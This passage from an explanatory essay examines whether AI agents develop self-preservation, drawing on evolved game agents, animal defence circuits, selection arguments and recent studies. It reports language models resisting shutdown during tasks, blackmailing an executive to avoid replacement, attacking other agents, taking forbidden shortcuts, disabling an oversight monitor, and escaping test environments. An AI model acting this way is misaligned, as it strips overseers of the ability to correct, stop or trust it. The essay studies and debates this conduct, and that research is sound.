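| Original | 8,000–15,000 | 16,000–20,000 |
| Eaten ghosts stay away | 13,000–19,000 | 20,000–26,000 |
| Two separate games | 41,000–43,500 | 43,000–45,000 |

In the original game, two-module networks that were free to evolve their own division scored significantly higher than networks with either designed division. In the simpler versions, the designed division did about as well statistically, although the highest scores came from networks with an escape module. A designed division seems to work well when the game keeps fleeing and chasing separate, and badly when the agent has to flee from one ghost while chasing another.

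The escape module helped Ms. Pac-Man score points as well as stay alive. To earn more points, she often put herself in danger by waiting at a junction until the ghosts were close, and then the module led her to a power pill with the ghosts right behind her. The first ghost she eats after a power pill is worth 200 points, and each further one is worth twice as much as the last, for a total of 3,000 if she eats all four. Schrum and Miikkulainen called this part of the network a "luring module" in 2014 and an "escape module" in 2016, and both names fit. In the pill-eating game, which had no power pills, the module was useful only for getting her out of traps.

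Calling it a survival module would be misleading, because most of the running away happened in the general module, which also did the eating and chasing. A few networks with only one module scored well, so separate modules weren't strictly necessary. In the 2014 experiments, the best of these single-module networks also lured ghosts, though it was worse at chasing them.

### One learner for each need

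Keramati and Gutkin's model rewards an agent for reducing its total distance from several bodily set points. A single learner has to work out how each action affects that total. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg and colleagues, 2023) compared single-learner agents of this kind with modular agents that had a separate learner for each need. The food learner received reward only for bringing the agent's food level closer to its set point.

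Each learner estimates how much future reward every available move would bring for its own need. The agent adds up the estimates for each move and picks the move with the highest total. Suppose an agent is both hungry and thirsty and has three options:

| Move | Food learner's estimate | Water learner's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to a large patch of food | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Right, to a pool | 1 | 7 | 8 |
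| Ahead, to a little of both | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The agent goes ahead, although neither learner gives that move its highest estimate. If the agent instead followed the single highest estimate, as in Schrum and Miikkulainen's choice between modules, it would go left. If it has just eaten and the food learner's estimates fall to 2, 0 and 1, the totals become 3, 7 and 6, so it goes right.

A single learner with perfect estimates of the same future would make the same choices as a modular agent, so the modular agent's advantage is in learning. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, which applies modular learning to human behaviour, explains that the burden on a standard learner grows exponentially with the number of quantities it has to track. If an agent has four needs and each can be at ten levels, a single learner has to deal with 10,000 combinations, while four separate learners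 deal with ten levels each, or 40 in all. But each separate learner may overestimate its future reward if it learns as though every later move will serve its own need.

The modular agents were much better at keeping their internal quantities in balance, according to the paper's summary, which accompanies Singularity Hub's *AI Agents With 'Multiple Selves' Learn to Adapt Quickly* (2023). They also coped better when their surroundings changed and when the number of needs increased. Dulberg and colleagues attribute this partly to exploration. Standard learners usually have to make some random moves to discover what the world contains. A modular agent explores without being told to, because once it has satisfied one need, it goes somewhere else to satisfy another.

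These agents received reward for meeting their bodily needs, and they looked after themselves well even though no part of them was devoted to survival. An agent that keeps its food, water and temperature in range will usually stay alive, even if none of its learners estimates how long it will live.

Harm van Seijen and colleagues had used a similar method for Ms. Pac-Man in 2017. They divided the game's reward into many small parts, such as one for each pill and each ghost, and their agent learned a separate estimate for each. It scored 999,990 points, the highest score possible in that version of the game. This qualifies the lesson from the evolved networks, because here a division chosen by the designers succeeded. Their division was much finer than "flee" and "chase", and adding up the estimates let a nearby ghost and a nearby pill affect the same move.

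### Distant, near and attacking predators

Animals seem to divide their defences partly by how close an attack is. The psychologist Michael Fanselow distinguishes three stages. A rat that has to feed in a dangerous place, but has not met a predator there, eats fewer, larger meals. If it detects a predator some way off, it usually freezes. When the predator is about to strike or has made contact, the rat jumps, bites or runs.

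Freezing and flight depend on partly different circuits. Both involve the periaqueductal grey, a region deep in the midbrain. In rats, damage to its lower part reduces freezing, whereas damage to its upper part can increase it. If one survival drive produced both responses, we would expect damage to it to weaken both.

The neuroscientist Dean Mobbs and colleagues found a related change in people by scanning volunteers' brains as they steered through a maze, chased by an artificial predator. The volunteers could get an electric shock if it caught them. As the predator came closer, brain activity shifted from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, towards the periaqueductal grey. Brain scans show which regions are active but not which ones a response requires, so the damage experiments in rats are stronger evidence for separate circuits.

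The evolved Ms. Pac-Man networks divided survival behaviour roughly as animal brains do. Their general module dealt with distant ghosts, and the other took over when capture was close. But only one module at a time could choose Ms. Pac-Man's moves, while regions of an animal's brain constantly influence one another.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux uses the term "survival circuits" for the brain systems that handle defence, feeding, fluid balance, temperature and reproduction. He argues that a defensive circuit can detect a threat and produce a response without the animal consciously feeling afraid, so a rat can freeze without thinking about its own death.

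An animal that switches between behaviours may not have a separate circuit for each. *Monkey plays Pac-Man with compositional strategies and hierarchical decision-making* describes macaques that seemed to follow one dominant strategy at a time. A model based on this idea described their decisions with over 90% accuracy. The monkeys also combined simple strategies to handle particular situations. A single circuit could produce all of this, just as Schrum and Miikkulainen's general module both fled from ghosts and chased them.

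### A danger that no module covers

An agent with a good response to every danger in its past can survive for a long time without representing its own survival. But it may ignore a new danger that doesn't trigger any of those responses. For example, suppose the hungry and thirsty agent can also take a path that leads to an off switch. Neither learner has experienced being off, so their estimates are arbitrary. If the estimates are 6 and 5, the total is 11 and the agent takes the path. It can't learn from the mistake unless someone turns it back on.

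Evolution also has trouble producing responses to rare situations. Nolfi's robots had to avoid other cylinders while carrying one, but at first they never evolved to do so because they seldom met another cylinder while carrying one. Penalizing failures worked much less well than putting a new cylinder in front of the robot each time it picked one up. An off switch that someone presses once in an agent's life gives even less opportunity for a response to evolve.

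A general planner need not have this gap. Suppose a planner in Ms. Pac-Man predicts where each move leads and compares the outcomes by how many pills she eats. If it learns that stepping on a red tile ends the game, it will avoid the tile for the same reason it avoids ghosts, because she can't eat any more pills after either one. It can do this without a module for red tiles or a wish to survive, but only if it knows what the tile does. Without that knowledge, it is no better protected than an agent that has only habits. MuZero is in the same position with its own off switch, which it doesn't know about.

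The number of modules doesn't determine whether an agent has the gap. A planner could have a separate learner for every need and still predict that all of them would go unmet if it were switched off, while an agent with a single module may have only habits. Many agents could have both habits and plans. People, for example, have fast defences against things that rush at them. They can't sense carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell, but those who know about it buy a detector.

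Two tests in Ms. Pac-Man could help tell these agents apart. In the first, the player sees a red tile remove a ghost from the game for good and then must decide whether to cross one herself. An agent with only specific responses would probably cross it, while an agent that can predict the end of its own game would go around it. The test should include a harmless blue tile that is just as unfamiliar, because an agent that avoids everything new would also avoid the red one.

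The second test puts the last pill next to a ghost, so that she can eat it but the ghost will certainly catch her right afterwards. If she wants survival only as a means to eating pills, she takes the pill, because no pills will be left after it. An agent that wants survival for its own sake would flee, and so would one with a strong habit of fleeing from ghosts. The red tile would distinguish these two, since only the agent that wants to survive should avoid it.

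Researchers could also damage parts of the network to measure what each contributes. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* does this with a small evolved network that plays Space Invaders, a game in which the player shoots aliens while dodging laser shots. If a single representation of survival guided all of an agent's caution, damaging it should make the agent careless about both ghosts and red tiles, but still able to steer and find pills. If the responses were separate, damaging one should leave the others intact.

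This method might miss a planner's reason to survive. A planner can work out each time that it needs to be running to eat the next pill, without storing "stay alive" anywhere. Damage to its ability to predict would then make it careless, but also worse at finding pills.

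## What natural selection preserves, and whether AI systems undergo it

Animals have defences against predators, hunger and cold because natural selection kept the ancestors whose defences worked. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun use this history to argue against fearing AI. They write that intelligence evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, which even the simplest organisms do by instinct. They argue that because AI systems did not undergo natural selection, they have intelligence without that instinct and can serve whatever goals people choose.

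They mainly argue against the fear that machines will want to dominate us. They think people connect intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank. The connection might seem less natural if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, since female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy and orangutans live mostly alone. Tooby (2015) had similarly argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that we project "primate dominance dramas" onto AIs.

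Elephants are good evidence that an intelligent animal need not seek dominance. But elephants and orangutans both avoid danger, so they aren't evidence that an intelligent animal can lack a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun's argument about survival works only if selection is the only thing that can produce the instinct, and they don't show that it is.

Tooby's reassurance also relied on what AI could do in 2015. He wrote that AIs had trivial motivations at most and could take only a narrow range of actions, such as turning a furnace on and off. He thought people could give AIs desires and the power to act on those desires, but that doing so would be insane. Developers have since built agents that carry out long plans on computers, so AI's range of actions is no longer narrow enough to offer much protection.

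LeCun is still unworried, but his recent reasons are mostly about design and ability. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. He replied that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the environments were leaky. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: AI domination of humanity is science fiction"; 박, 2026) reports that in Seoul on 12 October 2026 he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. The 2019 argument, by contrast, implied that even a superintelligent machine wouldn't want control.

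He also wants designers to hardwire guardrails such as empathy and submission to humans. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quotes him calling these the AI equivalent of instincts. But if designers can give a machine instincts, it could have them without an evolutionary history. Designers might also give it an instinct by accident.

### A drone that blows itself up

In his Human Progress essay, originally titled *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says he thinks people misunderstand machine goals because the only agents they used to know were animals. An animal wants food, safety and status because these helped its ancestors reproduce, and staying alive helps it get nearly all of them. A chess program's goal covers only one game, or even one move. Boudry recommends limiting the goals of future systems too, so that a system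 pursues a goal only while it is running and always accepts new instructions.

One reader objected that an AI moving around in the real world would have to protect itself or it would break. Boudry replied in the comments on the Human Progress newsletter with the example of an intelligent killer drone instructed to find its target and blow itself up. The drone has a body and can act in the world, but it has no instinct for self-preservation unless someone programs one. The reader answered that the drone must still preserve itself until it reaches the target, and Boudry said that it is only executing a strategy and wouldn't care about being switched off if its operators overruled the instruction.

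The drone is a good counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent wants to survive for its own sake. Its goal still gives it a reason to survive, since a drone that dodges anti-aircraft fire is more likely to reach its target. Whether it would accept a recall depends on its other goals. If its only goal is to destroy the target, a recall would prevent that just as being shot down would. It would turn back if it also had the goal of following its operators' latest instructions.

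Limiting a goal to the time the system is running doesn't remove the incentive to stay on either. A robot that earns a point for each cup of coffee it delivers while running earns more the longer it runs. Boudry's suggestion of setting the reward to zero after any resistance to shutdown helps only if people reliably detect the resistance. A robot that is off also earns zero from then on, so it loses nothing by resisting, and with a 10% chance of escaping notice it would expect to gain.

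In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says that the argument from goals applies to any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that the argument doesn't fit how people behave. Someone who goes to get you a coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or do everything possible to avoid being stopped. Mitchell's objection is a good reason not to assume that an agent will take extreme measures, but it doesn't rule out modest ones, since the person getting coffee does look before crossing the road.

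Zador and LeCun have to accept that a machine can have a reason to keep running even if it did not evolve. Hinton has to accept that a reason based on goals may end with the task, and that it doesn't explain why an agent would want to survive for its own sake, which natural selection might explain.

Natural selection may also affect AI models indirectly, even if they aren't products of it, because they learn from text written by people who are. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks imitation may reinforce the instrumental goal of survival because self-preservation is a pervasive theme in that text. Russell makes a similar point about imitation.

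### Why selection produces self-sacrifice

Natural selection preserves lineages, and sometimes an individual's death leaves more copies of its genes than its survival would. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves its barbed sting behind and dies. Workers of some South-East Asian ant species burst their own bodies in a fight and cover the attacker in toxic glue. Boudry mentions the bee's sting as an exception to the rule that evolved animals try to stay alive, along with the male praying mantis that the female eats after mating. These animals are exceptions only if we expect selection to preserve individuals.

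The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when this happens. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives at its own expense will spread if

$$rB > C.$$

Here $C$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and $B$ is the number of extra offspring its relatives have as a result. Relatedness, $r$, is roughly the chance that a relative has inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 0 for unrelated animals.

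Suppose an animal can drive off a predator at the cost of its own life. Surviving would let it have 2 more offspring ($C = 2$), while its death would let its relatives have 6 more ($B = 6$). If the relatives are full siblings ($r = 0.5$), $rB$ is 3, which is more than $C$, so selection favours the sacrifice. If they are first cousins ($r = 0.125$), $rB$ is only 0.75, so selection favours running away. A worker honeybee seldom has offspring of its own, so $C$ is close to 0 and selection can favour a fatal sting even when the benefit to the colony is small.

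Scientific American's *Robots Evolve to Look Out for Their Own* describes an experiment in which Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller tested the rule by evolving controllers for small wheeled robots. The robots foraged in groups of eight, pushing "food" objects to a collection area. A successful robot could keep the benefit of an object or share it. Each robot had 33 "genes" that determined how it used its sensors and behaved. The researchers compared groups of clones, groups with the equivalent of siblings or cousins, and groups of unrelated robots.

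Over 500 generations the robots became much better at foraging, and those with closer relatives around them became more altruistic. The researchers report that Hamilton's rule "always accurately predicts" the minimum relatedness needed for altruism to evolve. For example, if keeping an object is worth 1 unit of fitness to a robot and sharing it is worth 4 in total to the others, sharing should evolve only when relatedness is above 1/4.

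The robots gave up fitness, which reduced their own chance of being copied, but they didn't die for one another. Under Hamilton's rule, this loss counts in the same way as the offspring an animal gives up by dying, so the experiment supports the explanation of the bee's sting even though it didn't reproduce a fatal sacrifice. The researchers also note that the robots needed neither special genes for altruism nor sophisticated cognition.

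Running copies of an AI model are normally identical, so their relatedness under this rule is 1, like that of the cells in your body, many of which kill themselves when they are damaged or no longer needed. If selection acts on models, it should favour one that lets people switch off any single copy, as long as this helps the model as a whole to spread. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies and one refuses to stop. The refusal saves that copy, but the other 9,999 may be lost if the company withdraws the model. Selection would favour resisting the withdrawal of the whole model more than resisting the shutdown of one copy, especially if the replacement would be an unrelated model.

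### Hendrycks's case that AIs are under selection

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks selection does act on AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential copying, or differential fitness: some variants spread more than others.

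None of these requires DNA or sexual reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Google's Chrome spread because people preferred its features, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer became known as slow and unsafe and lost its users. Microsoft now focuses on a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

AI systems could meet the same conditions. Different companies want different agents, developers base new systems on old ones, and the most useful systems spread. Hendrycks expects competition to favour harmful traits too. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and rivals will have to copy it or lose business. Companies will also drop human checks that take time and seldom find anything.

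In Hendrycks's hypothetical future, some surviving agents persuade their overseers that having an off switch makes an agent less reliable. Others become so involved in power grids, finance or people's private lives that they are difficult to turn off. This can happen even if no developer wants it. He thinks many generations of AI could pass within one human generation because software can change quickly.

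Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an AI's information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. Such an AI could be indifferent to being switched off. Even if selection favours AIs that are selfish in this sense, we need a further argument to show that they will protect themselves.

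At that point Hendrycks relies partly on the argument from goals. Selection could then spread agents that try to survive because survival helps them achieve their goals, but it wouldn't be the original source of that reason.

### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. The conditions don't specify who selects or which traits they select for.

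The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology, makes the same point. If every copy inherits a trait unchanged, the average value of the trait, $\bar z$, changes in one generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves and $\bar w$ is its average. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.

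Suppose five of ten AI systems resist shutdown ($z = 1$) and the other five don't ($z = 0$). If developers base one new system on each resister and three on each of the others, the mean number of successors, $\bar w$, is 2 and the covariance is −0.5. The share of resisters therefore changes by −0.5/2 = −0.25, falling from 50% to 25%. If developers instead base three new systems on each resister and one on each of the others, the share rises to 75%. The systems meet all three conditions in both cases.

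Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. His broad definition includes deliberate breeding, but his conclusion relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI systems meet this test because developers decide which ones to develop, release and discard. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

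Domesticated doesn't mean safe, as they acknowledge. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems to kill.

Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich point out that although airlines compete fiercely, flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. But they say breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genes and still chose which animals and plants to breed, although some experiments produced poisonous potatoes.

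The comparison with airlines is reassuring only when customers can see the fault. They hear about plane crashes, but may mistake an agent that has quietly made itself hard to remove for a reliable product.

Domestication alone doesn't remove self-preservation either. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still run from fire. Breeders wanted tame animals and had little reason to select against the instinct to avoid injury. Dogs inherited that instinct from wolves, so they aren't a perfect comparison for machines that started without it.

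The recharging Khepera robot is a closer comparison. Its controllers started as random numbers and evolved to recharge the robot, even though Floreano and Mondada had complete control over which controllers to copy. Controlling reproduction therefore doesn't prevent self-preserving behaviour if that behaviour improves whatever people select for. Customers who choose the agents that finish the most long jobs might unintentionally choose agents that avoid interruption.

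An AI might also understand what developers are selecting for and hide its wish to survive. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because a long-term goal could give an AI a motive to deceive without any selection.

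### Which conditions hold for models today

Today's models clearly vary. In November 2026, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* covered recent releases including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon.

AI systems also inherit traits, although not as animals do. Hendrycks notes that even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Traits also pass between companies. Zvi's *AI #190* lists a new Microsoft model based on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also lists a continuing fight over "fraudulent distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.

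Boudry and Friederich think this kind of borrowing makes natural selection a less useful explanation because it tangles lineages. Engineers also make large, planned changes, whereas evolution in the wild works mostly through small, undirected ones. Traits can still spread, but borrowing and planned changes both make it harder to predict which ones will by looking at what happened to animals.

AI systems also undergo differential copying, since some models attract users and have successors while developers abandon others. But selection spreads self-preservation only if models that resist shutdown leave more successors than models that don't, and differences in popularity don't establish that they do.

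| | Source of inherited traits | Who decides what gets copied | Does avoiding death lead to more copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Parents | Nobody | Usually |
| Dogs | Parents | Mostly breeders | Only if breeders let the dog reproduce |
| Commercial AI models | Earlier models, often several | Developers, influenced by customers | Unclear |
| AIs that copy themselves | The AI that made the copy | The AIs, or nobody | Probably |

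Researchers could test whether selection favors resistance to shutdown in commercial models by measuring how strongly each model resists, then counting the later models that developers base on it. They would need to compare models of similar ability, because more capable models might both resist more and have more successors. Resistance could then spread as a by-product of selection for ability, even though no customer wants it.

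Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that copy themselves without human supervision. They call such systems "feral", like domestic animals that have escaped and breed on their own. If the copies varied and competed for computing power and money, those that were hardest to switch off would tend to persist. Boudry suggests in an essay that self-replicating AIs should probably be banned for this reason.

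Forlini reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Escaping human control once, as these agents did, doesn't make an AI feral in this sense. Selection would shape such agents only if they kept making copies that differed from one another, over many generations.

Boudry and Friederich add that a very intelligent AI would probably plan its successors deliberately instead of leaving them to blind selection. The outcome would then depend on the AI's own goals. If it wanted a long task finished, it would have a reason to design successors that were hard to stop.

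## Self-preserving behaviour in language-model agents

In some tests, language models resist being switched off, even though they have never faced predators and have no body to feed. The Khepera robot didn't need predators to evolve recharging either. Predators may still matter indirectly, through the human text that the models learn from.

Researchers have suggested four explanations for why a model might resist shutdown. During a test, the model may be trying to finish its task, or unclear instructions may leave it unsure whether it should allow the shutdown. Earlier, in training, it may have learned to imitate what people write about survival, or it may have been rewarded for getting past obstacles. Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, rewards might teach a model to finish its work whatever gets in the way, and an unclear instruction might then allow it to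 do so.

### Agents that could starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used eight language models to control agents in a simulated world. At each step, a model received a description of the squares around its agent and chose an action. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and an item of food supplied 50. An agent died if it ran out of energy. Agents could also share energy, kill another agent and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

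When food was plentiful, agents controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being asked to. A model that had learned how people write about living things might well do this. A drive to stay alive wouldn't explain it, since the parent gave up the energy from three items of food to reproduce.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per model.

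Adding a sentence that told the model it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks may therefore have reflected a genuine survival instinct. Imitation explains the result at least as well, because the sentence changed the kind of story the model was given but not the danger to its agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without the sentence.

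In the last experiment, the prompt ordered the agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. On one map the route was safe. On the other it crossed poison, and the prompt warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would die soon. These are the percentages of trials in which each model obeyed:

| Model | Safe route | Poisoned route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
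| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

The fall from 100% to 33% that Masumori and Ikegami emphasise occurred in three of the eight models. Three others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, walked into the poison every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had killed for energy in half of the earlier trials, so if a single survival instinct controlled its behaviour, it should have avoided the poison too.

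This experiment comes close to testing whether an agent values survival for its own sake or only as a means, because the agent has to die to do its task. But the models that obeyed advanced only about 6.7 squares north on the poisoned map, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure had nothing to gain by going on. A model might also have assumed that whoever gave the order didn't want the agent to die.

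Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models habits of reasoning about survival. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it because they didn't vary the training text. The prompts also encouraged human-like answers by listing each agent's descendants and asking for its "thoughts and feelings".

### Shutdown during a maths test

A model that protects a simulated creature isn't necessarily protecting itself. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. As Thorstad describes their 2026 study, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

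OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task and, given the information they had, shutdown would only interrupt it.

When Palisade instructed models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Chin reports a much higher rate, about 90%, for Grok 4 under a strong instruction. Palisade also varied where in the prompt the instruction appeared, which may explain the difference.

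Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the internals of AI models at Google DeepMind, ran a similar test in 2025 with a stricter measure, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in 16% of 1,000 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow shutdown. Its written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish the maths problems or save its answers. In most of these runs, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

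They then told the models that shutdown mattered more than the problems, and explained how to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro now complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The results were the same when the instructions said the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also reused the less clear instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. If they had valued survival for its own sake, they would have had just as much reason to resist after finishing the work. LeCun made the same prediction about the coffee robot.

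Unclear instructions explain why the models had a choice to make, but not why they so often chose to continue with the maths. Explaining that requires some tendency to finish tasks. Clear instructions could remove the resistance without removing this tendency if the models gave more weight to obeying the user. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results therefore support a combination of the two explanations, with the assigned task providing the motive.

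Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about the study by Schlatter and colleagues. The models had no opportunity to do serious harm. The researchers studied only one task. Most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4, and most of the other twelve models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Finally, Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the resistance in the models they tested by making the instructions clearer still.

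The last point doesn't extend to Grok 4, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test. The lack of serious harm matters for Thorstad's question of whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe, but it matters little for finding the source of the behaviour. His warning about relying on one task is more important here. Chin reports that in December 2025 Palisade also found some resistance in a robot, and that instructions reduced this resistance but didn't eliminate it.

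### Blackmail without an assigned goal

In a study Anthropic published in June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several companies in charge of e-mail at fictional businesses. They gave each model a harmless business goal, then either threatened to replace it or changed the company's plans to conflict with that goal. They also ran a version with no assigned goal, unlike the maths test, in which every model had work to finish.

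This study introduced the much-discussed scenario in which a model threatens to expose an executive's affair. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs when it had no ethical way to prevent the shutdown. According to Chin, an explicit instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced such behaviour but didn't eliminate it, so unclear instructions can't explain all of it.

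Anthropic found that most models still resorted to blackmail in the version of the test without an assigned goal, even though the e-mails in the scenario said that the replacement system had the same priorities and would do the job better. Bostrom's argument implies that an agent that cared only about its goal would usually welcome such a successor.

Some models doubted that the replacement really shared their priorities. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. A few wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented rules that allowed it. Anthropic thought the behaviour probably came from a mixture of a desire to survive, poor reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up, but couldn't tell how much each contributed.

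This is the study's best evidence against the view that models only protect a task they have been given. It isn't decisive, because a model can infer a task from its job. An e-mail assistant whose instructions contain no goal may still try to help the company, and may predict that it can't do so once it is shut down. The scenario also gave the model a dramatic way to avoid shutdown, which a model trained on many thrillers might take without having a goal of surviving or finishing a task.

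Anthropic also found that Claude blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that Claude was only playing along with an obvious fiction. But a model that thinks it is being tested may also behave better because it expects to be judged.

### When the shortcut stops being useful

If models protect themselves in order to finish their work, they should do so less when it doesn't help. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied whether it helped. They gave ten models seven ordinary office tasks on a computer, such as submitting analyses before the machine they were using shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which in this example was to interfere with the shutdown. The prompts never mentioned the shortcuts.

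Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each task under eight conditions, three times per model. Each condition therefore had 210 runs, and in seven of them the models took the shortcut this often:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Rule against the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, success described as critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, success described as critical and existential | 3 |
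| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

In the two conditions that allowed the shortcut, the models took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, so usefulness mattered even when the rules stayed the same. They took it most often when they had no other way to finish. Vague rules also made shortcuts more common, which fits the explanation that the behaviour comes from unclear instructions. Describing the stakes as existential made no detectable difference, although stories about survival often use such language.

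These counts include shortcuts unrelated to staying on, such as moving money between budgets without approval. Three of the seven tasks, including the one with the closing machine, produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts, but the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts covers all seven. The comparison therefore supports the general idea that models break rules as a means to an end, though it doesn't show how much less a model would resist its own shutdown if staying on were useless.

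Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues concluded that 83 of the 86 shortcuts were aimed at completing the task, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official procedure first. This looks more like an attempt to get unstuck than a plan to stay in operation.

Chin describes an earlier test, from December 2024, in which Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, varied how strongly OpenAI's o1 was told to pursue its goal. When told to pursue the goal at all costs, o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of runs. Without such strong instructions, it did so in less than 1% of runs. Apollo presented these as tests of what o1 could do, so they don't show how often it would behave this way in normal use.

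Other prompts have had effects that are harder to interpret. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) put models in scenarios where they were under pressure to survive, and added a sentence stressing the importance of the task, the model's own value or its long-term interests. Each version made risky choices more common in every model tested. The effect of stressing the task supports the explanation from tasks, but stressing the model's own value or interests had an effect too. Language about the model itself may have mattered more here than in the office tasks because these scenarios already emphasised survival.

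### Defending a role and protecting other models

A model might also defend itself because people in its position usually do. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a better-scoring one. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor.

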